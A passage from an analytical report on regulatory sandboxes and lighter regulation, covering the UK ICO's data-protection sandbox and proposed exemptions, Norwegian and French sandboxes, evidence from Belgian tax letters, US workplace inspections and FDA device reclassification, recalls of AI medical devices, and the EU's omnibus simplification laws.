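Eight projects whose dates the ICO has published took 14 to 24 months from sandbox entry to exit report. That is a long time for AI products, and other developers who could use the lessons have to wait just as long.

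### What participants misunderstood

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) covers the first round, for which 65 organisations applied. The ICO accepted ten, including Heathrow Airport, which wanted to use facial recognition at check-in and boarding, and nine finished. Although the ICO had selected them carefully, some misunderstood basic parts of the law:

- Who is responsible: a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles it on a controller's behalf. Participants with several partners struggled to tell which role each one had.
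- What counts as personal data: some thought that encrypting or hashing records (turning them into codes) made them anonymous. Records remain personal data if the organisation keeps the key, or if someone could identify people by combining them with other data.
- Whose risk matters: a DPIA is about harm to the people in the data, and participants confused this with risk to the organisation itself, such as a fine.
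- How much data to use: some were unsure how to justify including data sets whose relevance they had not yet worked out.

These mistakes can harm people. For example, a company that wrongly believes its records are anonymous may pass them on without telling anyone or protecting them properly. Finding such errors before launch is the sandbox's most plausible contribution to safety, and it does not require waiving any rules. The ICO noticed that participants who were most open about their difficulties seemed to learn the most, which supports Zetzsche et al.'s argument that entrepreneurs benefit from discussing problems freely.

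These lessons took much longer to reach other firms. In 2021 the sandbox team told colleagues who were preparing guidance about the misunderstandings over anonymity. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), which covers the next 14 participants, still described the final guidance as due later that year. Meanwhile, new participants were running into the same problems. Zamna, which helps airlines check passengers' documents, stored coded signals in its cloud without passengers' names. The ICO had to work out with the firm that these signals were still personal data, because the airlines could link them to individuals.

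### Changes to products and guidance

The clearest public benefit in the 2024 report came from Thames Valley Police, which leads a partnership that combines records from several services to study the causes of serious violence. The ICO pointed out further risks, including matching records to the wrong person, and helped the force reduce the amount of personal data it planned to use. Errors or leaks in the system cannot harm people whose records are left out, but the ICO did not publish the size of the reduction.

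Other changes are harder to judge. FlyingBinary was developing an online service to help patients with conditions such as eating disorders manage what they see on the internet. It had planned to switch off data sharing by default except in acute cases, when the service would have to share data with the patient's clinician. After discussions with the ICO, it decided to switch off sharing by default for everyone. The ICO regards this as a success for children's privacy. But the clinicians of the most seriously ill patients may receive less information, and the ICO accepts safeguarding as a compelling reason to share children's data. The change may have improved patients' privacy and harmed their health, but nobody has reported measuring either effect.

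Our Future Health, a research programme that collects volunteers' blood samples and health information, had intended to rely on consent as its legal basis for using the data. The ICO observed that this consent might be invalid, because the programme could not remove a volunteer's data from research it had already carried out. The programme now intends to rely on its legitimate interests and on rules for scientific research. This probably describes the law more accurately, but it does not in itself give volunteers more control.

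Good With, a start-up, was building an app that uses AI to produce a "financial readiness score" for people aged 18 to 24, partly from their conversations with a chatbot. Users can type anything into the chatbot, including health details the firm does not want, and Good With planned to remove these automatically. The ICO advised it to tell users what to type and what the software would delete, and pointed out that the firm needed a legal justification even to collect sensitive information and then delete it. The redaction seems to have been Good With's own idea, so only the notices and the legal analysis can be credited to the sandbox.

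Some projects also changed guidance. Yoti, which sells age-estimation technology, wanted to extend it to children aged six to twelve. The project helped the ICO amend its definition of when biometric data, such as measurements of a face, counts as "special category" data, which gets extra legal protection. According to the ICO, the amendment made the law clearer for organisations. The people whose faces are measured would also want to know whether it gave them more protection or less, particularly since Yoti had a commercial interest in the answer.

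The sandbox also gave participants credibility. The ICO told FutureFlow, a start-up whose software tracks financial crime, that its platform appeared likely to comply with data-protection law. This view covered only the platform as the ICO had seen it. Yet the beta review adds that prospective partners can proceed "with the confidence that FutureFlow's operating model is compliant". The ICO forbids participants to call a product "ICO-approved", but its own wording here is close to an approval. Brown and Piroska's criticism of riskwashing applies to statements like this.

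### An AI service that never launched

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) describes the work of the Cancer Awareness Trust, which joined the sandbox in April 2024. The trust planned a free website to answer questions about cancer. The site would use a commercial language model with the same retrieval design as AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, and cancer specialists would check the sources. Users could ask questions without an account or create a profile to get more personal answers.

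The trust did not intend to collect names or contact details from people without accounts, but IP addresses, other technical data and the questions themselves could still help to identify them. For example, if a woman wrote that her husband, the head teacher of a named village school, had advanced bowel cancer, many people could work out whom she meant even though she gave no name. The ICO and the trust therefore discussed filters to remove identifying details from questions, answers and system logs.

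In the same example, the woman cannot consent on her husband's behalf, so consent was a poor legal basis for this part of the service. The ICO thought legitimate interests might be more suitable, if the trust could show its use of the data was necessary and proportionate. Health data needs an additional legal condition, which would probably not cover other sensitive information, such as a user's religion.

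By the end, the trust had set out more clearly who was responsible for the data, improved its DPIA and redaction plans, and made plans to log less. It still had to settle how it would govern data sharing, keep data anonymous and update its medical sources. Updating the sources could have mattered most to patients, because the website could give outdated advice even if it protected their data well.

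The ICO's account has no test results comparable to AutoMedica's. It identifies inaccurate answers as a particularly significant risk in health and lists safeguards such as trusted sources, expert review and disclaimers, but it does not give an error rate. It also does not give a figure for how many identifying details the proposed filters would have caught. A data-protection regulator may not be the right body to test medical accuracy, but it could reasonably ask for the figure on the filters.

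The ICO learned before publishing the report that the trust had gone into liquidation, so it concentrated on lessons for other organisations. Other charities can reuse the analysis of free-text questions, consent and anonymity, but they cannot learn whether the safeguards worked, because the trust closed before the service could provide that evidence.

### What the ICO measures

Thirteen of the 14 participants in the 2024 report rated the sandbox team's work at the planning stage, giving it an average score of 9.7 out of 10. Eight of the 14 also completed a survey after their projects, and all eight agreed or strongly agreed that they understood better how to comply and felt more confident about developing products that protect privacy. The ICO called this a "strong indicator" of a positive impact on data-protection practices. It is fairly weak evidence of that, because participants can be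 confident and still fail to comply, as was presumably the case for those in the first round who mistook hashed data for anonymous data.

Nearly all eight also said they had saved money. Two estimated savings of £100,000 to £499,999 each and two of £20,000 to £49,999 each, a total of £240,000 to about £1.1 million. Part of the saving was on lawyers and consultants. If ICO staff did the same work at public expense, much of the saving was a transfer from taxpayers to participants, although the public may get some of it back when other organisations use the exit reports. The much larger figure in the ICO's *Creating up to £233 million of economic value for businesses* (2026) also covers its helpline, online tools and other services, so it is not an estimate of the sandbox's value.

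CIPL (2025), a think tank that works on data policy, advises organisations to set measurable success criteria before they enter a sandbox. The Cancer Awareness Trust's objectives were to map its data, consider its legal bases, develop an ethical framework and explore ways to anonymise data. It could have met all four without showing that its users were any safer. An objective such as "the filter removes at least 99 per cent of names from a sample of 10,000 questions" would have been harder to meet and more useful to other developers.

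The ICO is well placed to find out what happened next, because it receives complaints and breach reports about all kinds of organisations. Comparing participants with others would still be difficult, since only 23 projects had finished in the first two groups and serious breaches are fairly rare. Returning to each participant a year after its exit report would be more practical. For example, staff could check whether FlyingBinary's sharing settings are still off by default, or how much unwanted health information Good With's redaction still misses.

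### Norway and France

Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox for AI since 2021. It offers guidance rather than exemptions and publishes a report on each project. One of the first projects came from NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave so that its staff could decide who needed a follow-up meeting. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV could lawfully use such predictions to support its decisions, but was less certain that NAV could use past claimants' records to build the model.

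This did not clear the way for the product, but it was useful regulatory learning because it identified a gap in the law. Lawmakers could then openly debate how to address it, including whether the records of people who claimed sick pay years ago should be used in this way.

France's regulator, the CNIL, also opened its sandbox in 2021 and does not lift any GDPR duties. It chooses a theme for each round, starting with health, then educational technology and AI in public services. The ICO now admits participants one at a time as places become free. Themed rounds probably make it easier to see whether a problem is common in a sector or specific to one product, but applicants have to wait for the next round.

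### The proposed exemptions

Advice alone cannot solve NAV's difficulty, and the ICO makes a similar argument for its new scheme. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reports the regulator's view that existing sandboxes cannot easily support tests that use real people's data and push the boundaries of data-protection principles, or handle questions that several regulators must settle together. The scheme, a "statutory regulatory sandbox", would release participants from selected data-protection duties for a limited time, under the ICO's supervision.

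The ICO (2025) first proposed the idea in a letter to the Prime Minister that January, promising "strict governance controls" and suggesting that the results could inform later reforms. In March, the ICO's *Package of measures unveiled to drive economic growth* (2025) named schemes in Japan and South Korea as models and acknowledged that full legal assurance for participants would require a change in the law. IAPP's *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress* reported that the ICO planned to start by offering assurance against enforcement of the consent rules for advertising designed to protect privacy. By January 2026, the ICO (2026) had obtained government funding to study and design the wider scheme.

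The argument for the scheme is strongest when a rule prevents regulators from learning whether it is necessary. For example, a new type of advertising may reveal so little about each person that asking for consent protects nobody, but this is hard to establish without a test. The people in such a test are in a weaker position than customers in a fintech sandbox, who at least choose to use a new product. If the exemption suspends the consent requirement, people may not know they are taking part, and are then unlikely to complain. Some effects may also outlast the exemption. A firm can delete its records when a test ends, but it can't retrieve data that has leaked, and removing one person's influence from a trained AI model is difficult.

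An exemption could also affect people's right to sue. *Data, privacy and cyber in July 2026* (Allnutt, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Court of Appeal ruling that month in favour of Dale Vince, whose picture a newspaper group had placed beside headlines about misconduct he had no part in. As far as the parties knew, it was the first successful claim of its kind for unfair use of personal data. An exemption that made the conduct lawful could rule out similar claims, unless Parliament kept a route to compensation.

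In findings published in July 2026, the ICO concluded that the scheme was feasible. MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026) reports that the scheme would need safeguards for people's rights and for the regulator's independence. Independence matters because the government, which is promoting the scheme for economic growth, could press the regulator to approve tests. The ICO also emphasised public trust. These aims are sensible, but how well they protect people will depend on details such as who can stop a test and whether participants must pay compensation.

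*UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the ICO expects about 36 organisations to use the scheme up to 2040, which would be fewer than three a year if it opened in 2028. The ICO still thinks the benefits could be significant. With so few participants, much of the public benefit would probably have to come from what regulators and other firms learn, so publishing full results, including failures, would be more important than in the existing sandbox.

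The scheme would need an Act of Parliament, so the decision now rests with the government. The ICO wrote its report partly to inform the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, but in August it was unclear whether ministers intended to legislate for a data-protection sandbox (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox*). On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). It inherits the proposal and also the ICO's promise to make the existing sandbox faster and give participants clearer conclusions, which it can keep without a new law.

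## Experiments and natural experiments on lighter rules and fewer inspections

The ICO's proposed exemptions depend on an assumption about what happens to people when a regulator lifts a duty. Sandboxes have not tested that assumption well, because most left the law in force and the others had no comparison group for measuring harm. Researchers have better evidence from tax collection, workplace safety and medical devices, where they could compare people or firms under lighter treatment with similar ones under heavier treatment. They studied quite different changes. Belgium made a duty easier to understand, American inspectors inspected some workplaces and not others, and the FDA dropped checks that certain devices had to pass before sale.

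### Simpler letters to Belgian taxpayers

The largest experiments concern letters from Belgium's tax administration. De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (*How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, 2020; *Journal of Political Economy*, 2021) helped the administration rewrite three standard letters. The new versions were shorter, highlighted the deadline and what the taxpayer had to do, and left out most other information. Tax rates and penalties stayed the same. Which letter people received depended on the last two digits of their national identity number or, for the tax bill, their day of birth, so the groups should have differed only by chance.

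| Letter | Taxpayers in the trial | Complied after the old letter | Gain from the simpler letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill (pay within 60 days) | 1,216,317 | 72.8% | 0.5 points |
| Reminder to late payers (pay within 14 days) | 229,751 in the first of two years | about 44% | 10 points |
| Reminder to late filers (file within 21 days) | 148,925 | about 34% | 2.6 points |

The gain was largest for the payment reminder, which had been the worst of the old letters. The old version scattered the necessary instructions through a long technical text, part of which was meant only for the administration's own staff. The old tax bill already grouped the instructions together, so there was less to improve.

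Some taxpayers also received a sentence about the penalties for non-compliance, which added 0.5 to 2.8 points. Appeals to civic duty had no effect or a slightly negative one. In a fourth experiment, the administration showed about half of 1.5 million online filers a chart of public spending before they filed, and their reported income did not change.

Much of the gain came from people paying sooner. Among late payers, the new letter's 10-point lead over the old one had shrunk to 6.9 points after 30 days and to 1 point after 180 days. By then the administration had pursued the remaining debtors with registered letters, garnishments and bailiffs.

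Officials acted more often once a debt passed a certain size, so the economists could separate the effect of the letter from the effect of enforcement. Among people with the old letter, the chance of enforcement action rose from 21 to 36 per cent just above that threshold, and the share who had paid after 180 days rose by 6.1 points to about 87 per cent. The simpler letter raised eventual payment by 4.4 points just below the threshold but made almost no lasting difference above it, so clear wording helped most where officials were least likely to follow up. The working paper gives two figures, 5.2 and 7.7 points, for how much the letter would have raised payment without any follow-up. The redesign cost about €80,000 and brought in or saved €3.9 million.

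This is strong evidence for clarifying duties, but it has limits. A taxpayer has to do one thing by one date, and the tax office knows immediately whether it has happened, whereas managing the risks of an AI system takes more than a single step, and an official may need weeks to judge whether a firm has done enough. The simpler letter also had little effect on people who were very likely to default, so clarity mostly helps those who are willing and able to comply. Finally, the experiments didn't change the duty itself, so they are not evidence for narrowing duties.

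### Random inspections of workplaces

Belgium's enforcement threshold suggests that official attention matters even when a duty is clear. Workplace inspections in the United States provide a more direct test, with injuries as the outcome.

California's safety inspectors choose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 that were eligible for an inspection but did not get one. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as its counterpart, had at least ten employees and had gone at least two years without an inspection. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, relative to the comparison firms. The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, which are probably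 harder for an employer to manipulate than its own safety log. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close.

The US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as "moderate" in a review with the same title. The researchers did not have the list the inspectors had drawn names from, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group.

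The same researchers then studied a federal programme without this weakness. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose among workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, being chosen reduced injuries serious enough to cause absence from work by 3 per cent over four years. The result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

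However, OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces drawn in the lottery, and within three years it had also inspected 24 per cent of those not drawn. Being drawn therefore raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, and dividing the 3 per cent effect by 0.56 gives roughly 5 per cent per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect of 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, presumably because it follows workplaces for five years and uses a different estimation method. The true figure is uncertain, but an inspection looks cheap even on the cautious estimate. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA would have spent $1,400 for every serious injury prevented if an inspection prevents 2.4, and $4,250 if it prevents 0.8, the foundation's figure. Neither amount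 includes what employers spent on fixing hazards.

These studies measure the effect of one more inspection, so they may understate the harm from cutting a whole programme. Both the inspected and the uninspected workplaces knew that an inspector might come. If OSHA announced an end to inspections, the uninspected workplaces might also become less careful, and randomly choosing which workplaces to inspect cannot measure that effect.

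A regulator can sometimes inspect less without protecting people less, though. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was expected to prevent the most, and nearly as many by simply inspecting those with the highest expected injuries. So half as many well-chosen inspections might have protected workers about as well as the inspections OSHA actually did. But OSHA could choose well only because it had years of injury records for each workplace.

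### American devices moved to a lower risk class

Besides inspecting firms, device regulators check products before sale, and the FDA's decisions to drop some of those checks are the best natural experiment on lighter approval. American law sorts medical devices into three classes, which differ from the British classes that applied to TORTUS. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval. Class II devices usually need only a 510(k) clearance, based on similarity to an existing product. For Class I devices, makers usually only have to register their facility. In a survey of mostly young firms, meeting the FDA's requirements cost an average of $75 million for full approval and $24 million for 510(k) clearance.

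The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device down a class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the types it moved down between 1980 and 2015 with similar types whose class did not change. The data come from patents, FDA records, insurance claims and the FDA's database of adverse events. The study includes 12 types that went from Class III to Class II, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and many more that went from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing.

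| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Check that makers escaped | Full approval | 510(k) clearance |
| Legal defence based on following FDA rules | Kept | Lost |
| Patents per year | Up 140–337% | Up 62%, but not significant against the preferred comparison group |
| New firms per year | Up 600%, from a base of 0.1 | Up 72% |
| Price of related outpatient procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
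| Hospitalisations in adverse-event reports | No consistent change, possibly a rise | Down 61–71% |

The gains for innovation are large, although some of the percentage increases start from tiny numbers. A 600 per cent rise, for example, took the number of new firms per device type from 0.1 to 0.7 a year. Surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA dropped a check meant to prevent them (last row).

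Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits, which some theorists favour as a substitute for approval rules. In the 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by showing that it had followed the FDA's requirements. When a device moved to Class I, it no longer needed a check before sale, but its maker lost that defence and faced a greater legal risk if the device hurt somebody. Makers of devices that moved from Class III to Class II kept their legal protection, and their products did not become measurably safer.

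Two further results support this explanation. First, injuries fell less at small firms, which can escape large damages by going bankrupt, and the share of small firms' injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after the change. Second, when the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not improve. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because the check disappeared while liability stayed the same. It is also fairly reassuring, because safety did not get detectably worse.

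The effect also depended on how long a type of device had been on the market. Older types tended to become safer after the move, while newer ones tended to become less safe. Rogers estimates that the effect changed direction at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These estimates are rough, and in an alternative calculation, the relation between age and safety for moves to Class I was too weak to distinguish from chance. The general pattern is still plausible, because engineers know how an old type of device fails and have written standards to prevent it.

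The data behind the safety results have a weakness. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft, Fiedler points out that the FDA's database changed in the same years as many of the moves to Class I. It began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. The counts from before the moves are therefore small and come from different sources than the later counts, so similar trends before the moves are less reassuring than usual.

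Rogers's current version includes some checks on this. Dividing injuries by the number of procedures gives similar results, but that was possible for only 15 of the device types that moved to Class I. Comparing serious reports with all reports leads to the same conclusion. That comparison helps if reporting rose equally for serious and minor problems, but new kinds of reporter may have changed the mix. The bias would matter only if it affected the reclassified devices differently from the comparison devices, and nobody has ruled that out.

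The FDA also chose which devices to move, picking types with few reported injuries or with risks it thought it could control by other means. The results therefore apply to devices near the low-risk end of their class. They do not show what would happen if the FDA exempted an average device, let alone a new one.

### Devices approved first in Europe

Evidence on new medical devices is less favourable to lighter approval. The EU used to let many devices onto the market sooner than the United States did. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) used this difference in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

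Regulators or makers issued an alert or recall for 62 of the 232 devices that the EU approved first (27 per cent) and for 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14 per cent). After adjustment for time on the market, medical field, type of approval and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices. The confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 6.2) because only 11 US-first devices had an alert or recall.

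This study cannot show that European approval caused the difference. Makers decide where to apply first, and a maker with weak evidence has a good reason to start with the regulator that asks for less. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that had not won American approval by the end of the study, some of which may have been poor products that American reviewers would have rejected. The researchers adjusted for this group in their model, but they could not measure each device's quality before approval. Even if makers' choices explained the whole difference, it would show that weaker products go where the check is lighter, which is the worry about firms choosing lenient sandboxes.

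Earlier access may also have helped European patients less than it seems. One of the researchers told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European doctors appeared to wait for the American trial results before recommending a device. But makers had published the main trial for only 37 of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes an email in which one of the private bodies that approve devices in Europe said it was working on behalf of the manufacturer and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive. The EU has since replaced its device law, so these figures describe the old system.

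### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Medical AI is the only kind of AI for which researchers have linked lighter checks before sale to recorded failures afterwards. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) explains that a maker can get a program cleared by showing that it resembles an earlier one, which may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still earlier one, possibly without a proper clinical test of any of them.

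Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without any reported clinical validation had about 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds.

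Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead listed companies to launch too soon. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell far more devices, since they account for 99 per cent of the units recalled. More users find more faults, and a large company is also more likely to have staff who handle recalls, so recalls partly reflect how closely devices are monitored.

The researchers also found that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because the FDA cleared many of the AI devices only recently and their later recalls have not happened yet, while the devices in the older comparison had more time to fail. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

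A newer study makes the link with missing evidence look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices cleared up to August 2024 and counted 43 with a recall. The difference between 60 and 43 recalled devices, in nearly the same population, suggests that matching devices to recalls involves a good deal of judgement. The raw figures of Ren and colleagues do agree with the earlier study:

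| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But whether a product included hardware mattered more. Makers or the FDA recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1 per cent of standalone programs. After the researchers adjusted for this and other features, devices missing information about a clinical study had a recall rate only 1.39 times that of other devices, and the plausible range (0.84 to 3.52) includes no effect. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one. Because there were only 43 recalls, the researchers used a statistical method that shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid finding patterns in noise,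 so the true effect may be larger than 1.39.

Problems with how people used a device were among the strongest predictors of a later recall. Most makers test on stored data, where these problems may be hard to find because they appear when a tired doctor uses the program or a patient is unusual. Similarly, TORTUS's guardrail failed because real clinicians behaved differently from the simulated ones.

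AI devices tested in a clinical study probably fail less often, but some of the apparent benefit comes from differences between the products. Recalls are also a poor measure of patient harm. A program that misses one more tumour in every 50 than it should may never be recalled, because no single hospital sees enough cases to notice.

### The exemption that the FDA refused

The FDA has twice faced proposals that would have provided a direct test of lighter rules. One, made by US health officials in January 2021, would have exempted broad classes of products from 510(k) review, including some AI software for radiology. Radiology societies objected, and the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie.

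In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a company that makes such software, asked for a narrower exemption. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the exemption would have let a vendor with clearance for one radiology program launch further products without a new application, if it met requirements for studies after sale. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that this would let through entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

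In April 2026, the FDA denied a 510(k) exemption request for radiology AI devices. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency was concerned about uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The agency also rejected the idea that one clearance proves a company competent. "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient", it wrote in a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. This view is more sceptical than the one behind its precertification pilot, in which it had hoped to rely on companies' records. It suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead of seeking an exemption.

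Rogers's results support the refusal, although the paper generally favours deregulation. The exemption would have freed makers from 510(k) review. The paper's estimated crossing point for that step is 63 years on the market, and the oldest AI device on the FDA's list dates from 1995. Age is also a misleading measure for software. A chest X-ray program built on a new kind of model may do the same job as one from the 1990s, but it can fail in ways the older one never did.

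### Why the results do not conflict

The results of these studies differ because the changes had different effects on firms' and people's reasons to take care. Simpler letters improved compliance and the lightest device class became safer, while fewer inspections led to more injuries and quicker approval was associated with more recalls.

A clearer letter removed a source of honest mistakes while leaving every penalty in place, and it worked partly by making the threat of penalties easier to see. An inspection puts pressure on firms that understand their duties but have let them slide, and it may show them hazards they had overlooked. Dropping a check before sale removes a barrier that stops some bad products, so the effect depends on whether anything else stops them. With ventilator tubing, engineers knew the usual faults, injured patients could sue, and their lawyers had just gained an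 advantage. Nobody yet knew the faults of a new heart device in 2008, and they emerged in the first patients to receive it.

A government could therefore sensibly combine these changes by rewriting its guidance, spending the savings on better-chosen inspections, and dropping checks only for old products whose makers can pay for harm. The danger is that all of these changes are called "simplification", so a politician can cite the success of Belgium's letters to support a law that removes a check.

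### What carries over to AI

The evidence on clarity applies best to AI. The ICO's participants confused anonymous with coded data and misjudged who was responsible for it, so honest mistakes are common among firms that handle data. Clearer guidance should reduce them whatever the technology. The size of the effect will differ for AI, because few AI duties are as simple as paying a bill. Regulators could measure it by sending new guidance to a random half of the firms that must follow a rule, then checking the same documents in both groups six months later. This would cost very little and work better than surveys that ask firms whether they feel more confident.

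Inspections should also help, perhaps more than in workplaces, because people harmed by AI often cannot tell. An injured worker knows about the injury and can usually file a compensation claim, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program sees only a refusal. An inspector with access to the program's logs could compare rejection rates across thousands of applicants and find patterns that no single applicant could see. But because these harms are hard to see, it is also hard to choose whom to inspect. OSHA could target the workplaces with the most injuries. An AI regulator without similar records would have to start with random visits, which would give it the data to choose better later.

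The evidence for dropping checks before sale applies least well to AI, because it depends on liability. An AI system may cause small losses to many people, none of whom has enough at stake to sue. It may also be unclear who should pay, as when a hospital buys a program from a start-up that built it on another company's model, and each can blame the others. Until courts or legislators settle such questions, a government that removes a check cannot assume that the threat of lawsuits will replace it. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check them. That could work for medical devices that cause visible injuries, but insurers cannot easily price harm that nobody records.

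Lighter checks are easier to defend when a manufacturer adds a well-understood program to an established machine than when software ranks job applicants or decides on benefits. If the machine failed, the injuries would be visible, the manufacturer probably has assets and insurance, and engineers already have standards for the machine.

None of these studies closely matches postponement, the EU's main change for high-risk systems. The nearest case is from 2015, when the FDA dropped a check for a limited time and left liability unchanged. Safety did not change, but the devices were old and low-risk. The comparison with early European approvals is more relevant to new products, and it suggests that some faults a working check would have caught will reach the public during the delay.

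## What the EU omnibus laws removed, postponed or clarified

Rogers could measure what happened after the FDA dropped checks on medical devices because many of those changes were decades old. The EU's simplification laws are much newer. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, presented its first omnibus package in February 2025 and its twelfth in June 2026. The packages range from farm subsidies to car testing, and the Commission's overview lists 30 proposals. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, had adopted 12 of these proposals by mid-November 2026, including the one on AI.

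### What the first package removed

The first package changed two sustainability laws. One requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other requires due diligence, which means looking for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains and dealing with what they find.

According to the law firm Eubelius, the reporting duty used to cover listed companies and any company that met two of three conditions (250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a balance sheet of €25 million). It now covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. About 90 per cent of the companies previously covered have dropped out, according to *EU Gives Final Approval For CSRD and CSDDD Simplification* (2026), an article by the British trade association BPMA. The due diligence law now applies from 5,000 employees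 and €1.5 billion in turnover and no longer requires companies to adopt a climate transition plan, the news service Agence Europe reports.

Legislators also dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability for companies that neglect due diligence, so each member state will decide whether victims can sue. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) adds that they deleted a planned review of how well the rules on liability and penalties work. In Rogers's study, the threat of lawsuits was the most likely reason that some devices became safer after the FDA dropped a check. EU legislators weakened both the due diligence duty and the threat of lawsuits, and the deleted review might have shown whether this did any harm.

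The same package narrowed the EU's carbon charge on imported goods in a better way, exempting about 182,000 importers, or 90 per cent. The European Commission's *2025 Overview Report* (2025) estimates that the charge still covers 99 per cent of the emissions, because the exempted importers bring in so little. The 90 per cent figure for the reporting duty is a share of companies and does not measure how much pollution or abuse they are responsible for, so it is hard to say how much protection the EU gave up.

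### Savings that are still forecasts

The European Commission wants to cut €37.5 billion a year from administrative costs by 2029. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Cutting Red Tape, Preserving Standards* (2025) gives the baseline as an estimated €150 billion, so the target is a 25% cut. The Commission says its simplification proposals "have resulted in" more than €22 billion of net annual savings up to July 2026, but that total includes proposals that are not yet law. Its estimates for the twelve omnibus packages add up to about €14 billion, of which about €8 billion comes from the four packages that legislators have adopted in full.

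Even the €8 billion is a forecast, and it covers only the cost of paperwork, not anything the public loses when companies stop reporting or checking. In its *Simplification Report April 2026* (2026), Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, forecasts savings of €7.76 billion for its members, but it thinks the EU is still better at adding regulatory costs than at removing them.

It is probably too early for anyone to have measured the actual effects. EPC's *Tracking progress in the EU's simplification effort* (2026) found in February that most measures were still under negotiation and that practical progress was limited. The narrower reporting rules entered into force only the following month.

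Researchers could eventually use the new threshold as a natural experiment by comparing companies just above and just below 1,000 employees. But they would need data on pollution or working conditions from another source, because the smaller companies will have stopped reporting.

### Missing impact assessments

Under its "Better Regulation" rules, the Commission normally studies the likely effects of an important proposal and consults the public before presenting it. It did neither for the change to the due-diligence law, because it considered the matter urgent. Civil-society organisations complained about this, and about earlier proposals on migrant smuggling and farming, to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates how EU institutions behave.

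The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Commission replied that its rules are not binding and allow exceptions, that the economy was getting worse, and that companies would soon have had to follow the original law. The complainants pointed out that the Commission was relying partly on the impact assessment for that law, which had favoured a broad scope and firm duties. If circumstances had changed enough to justify rewriting the law so soon, the old assessment was presumably out of date too. This seems right, and the Commission's point about timing is a better reason for a quick postponement than for permanent cuts.

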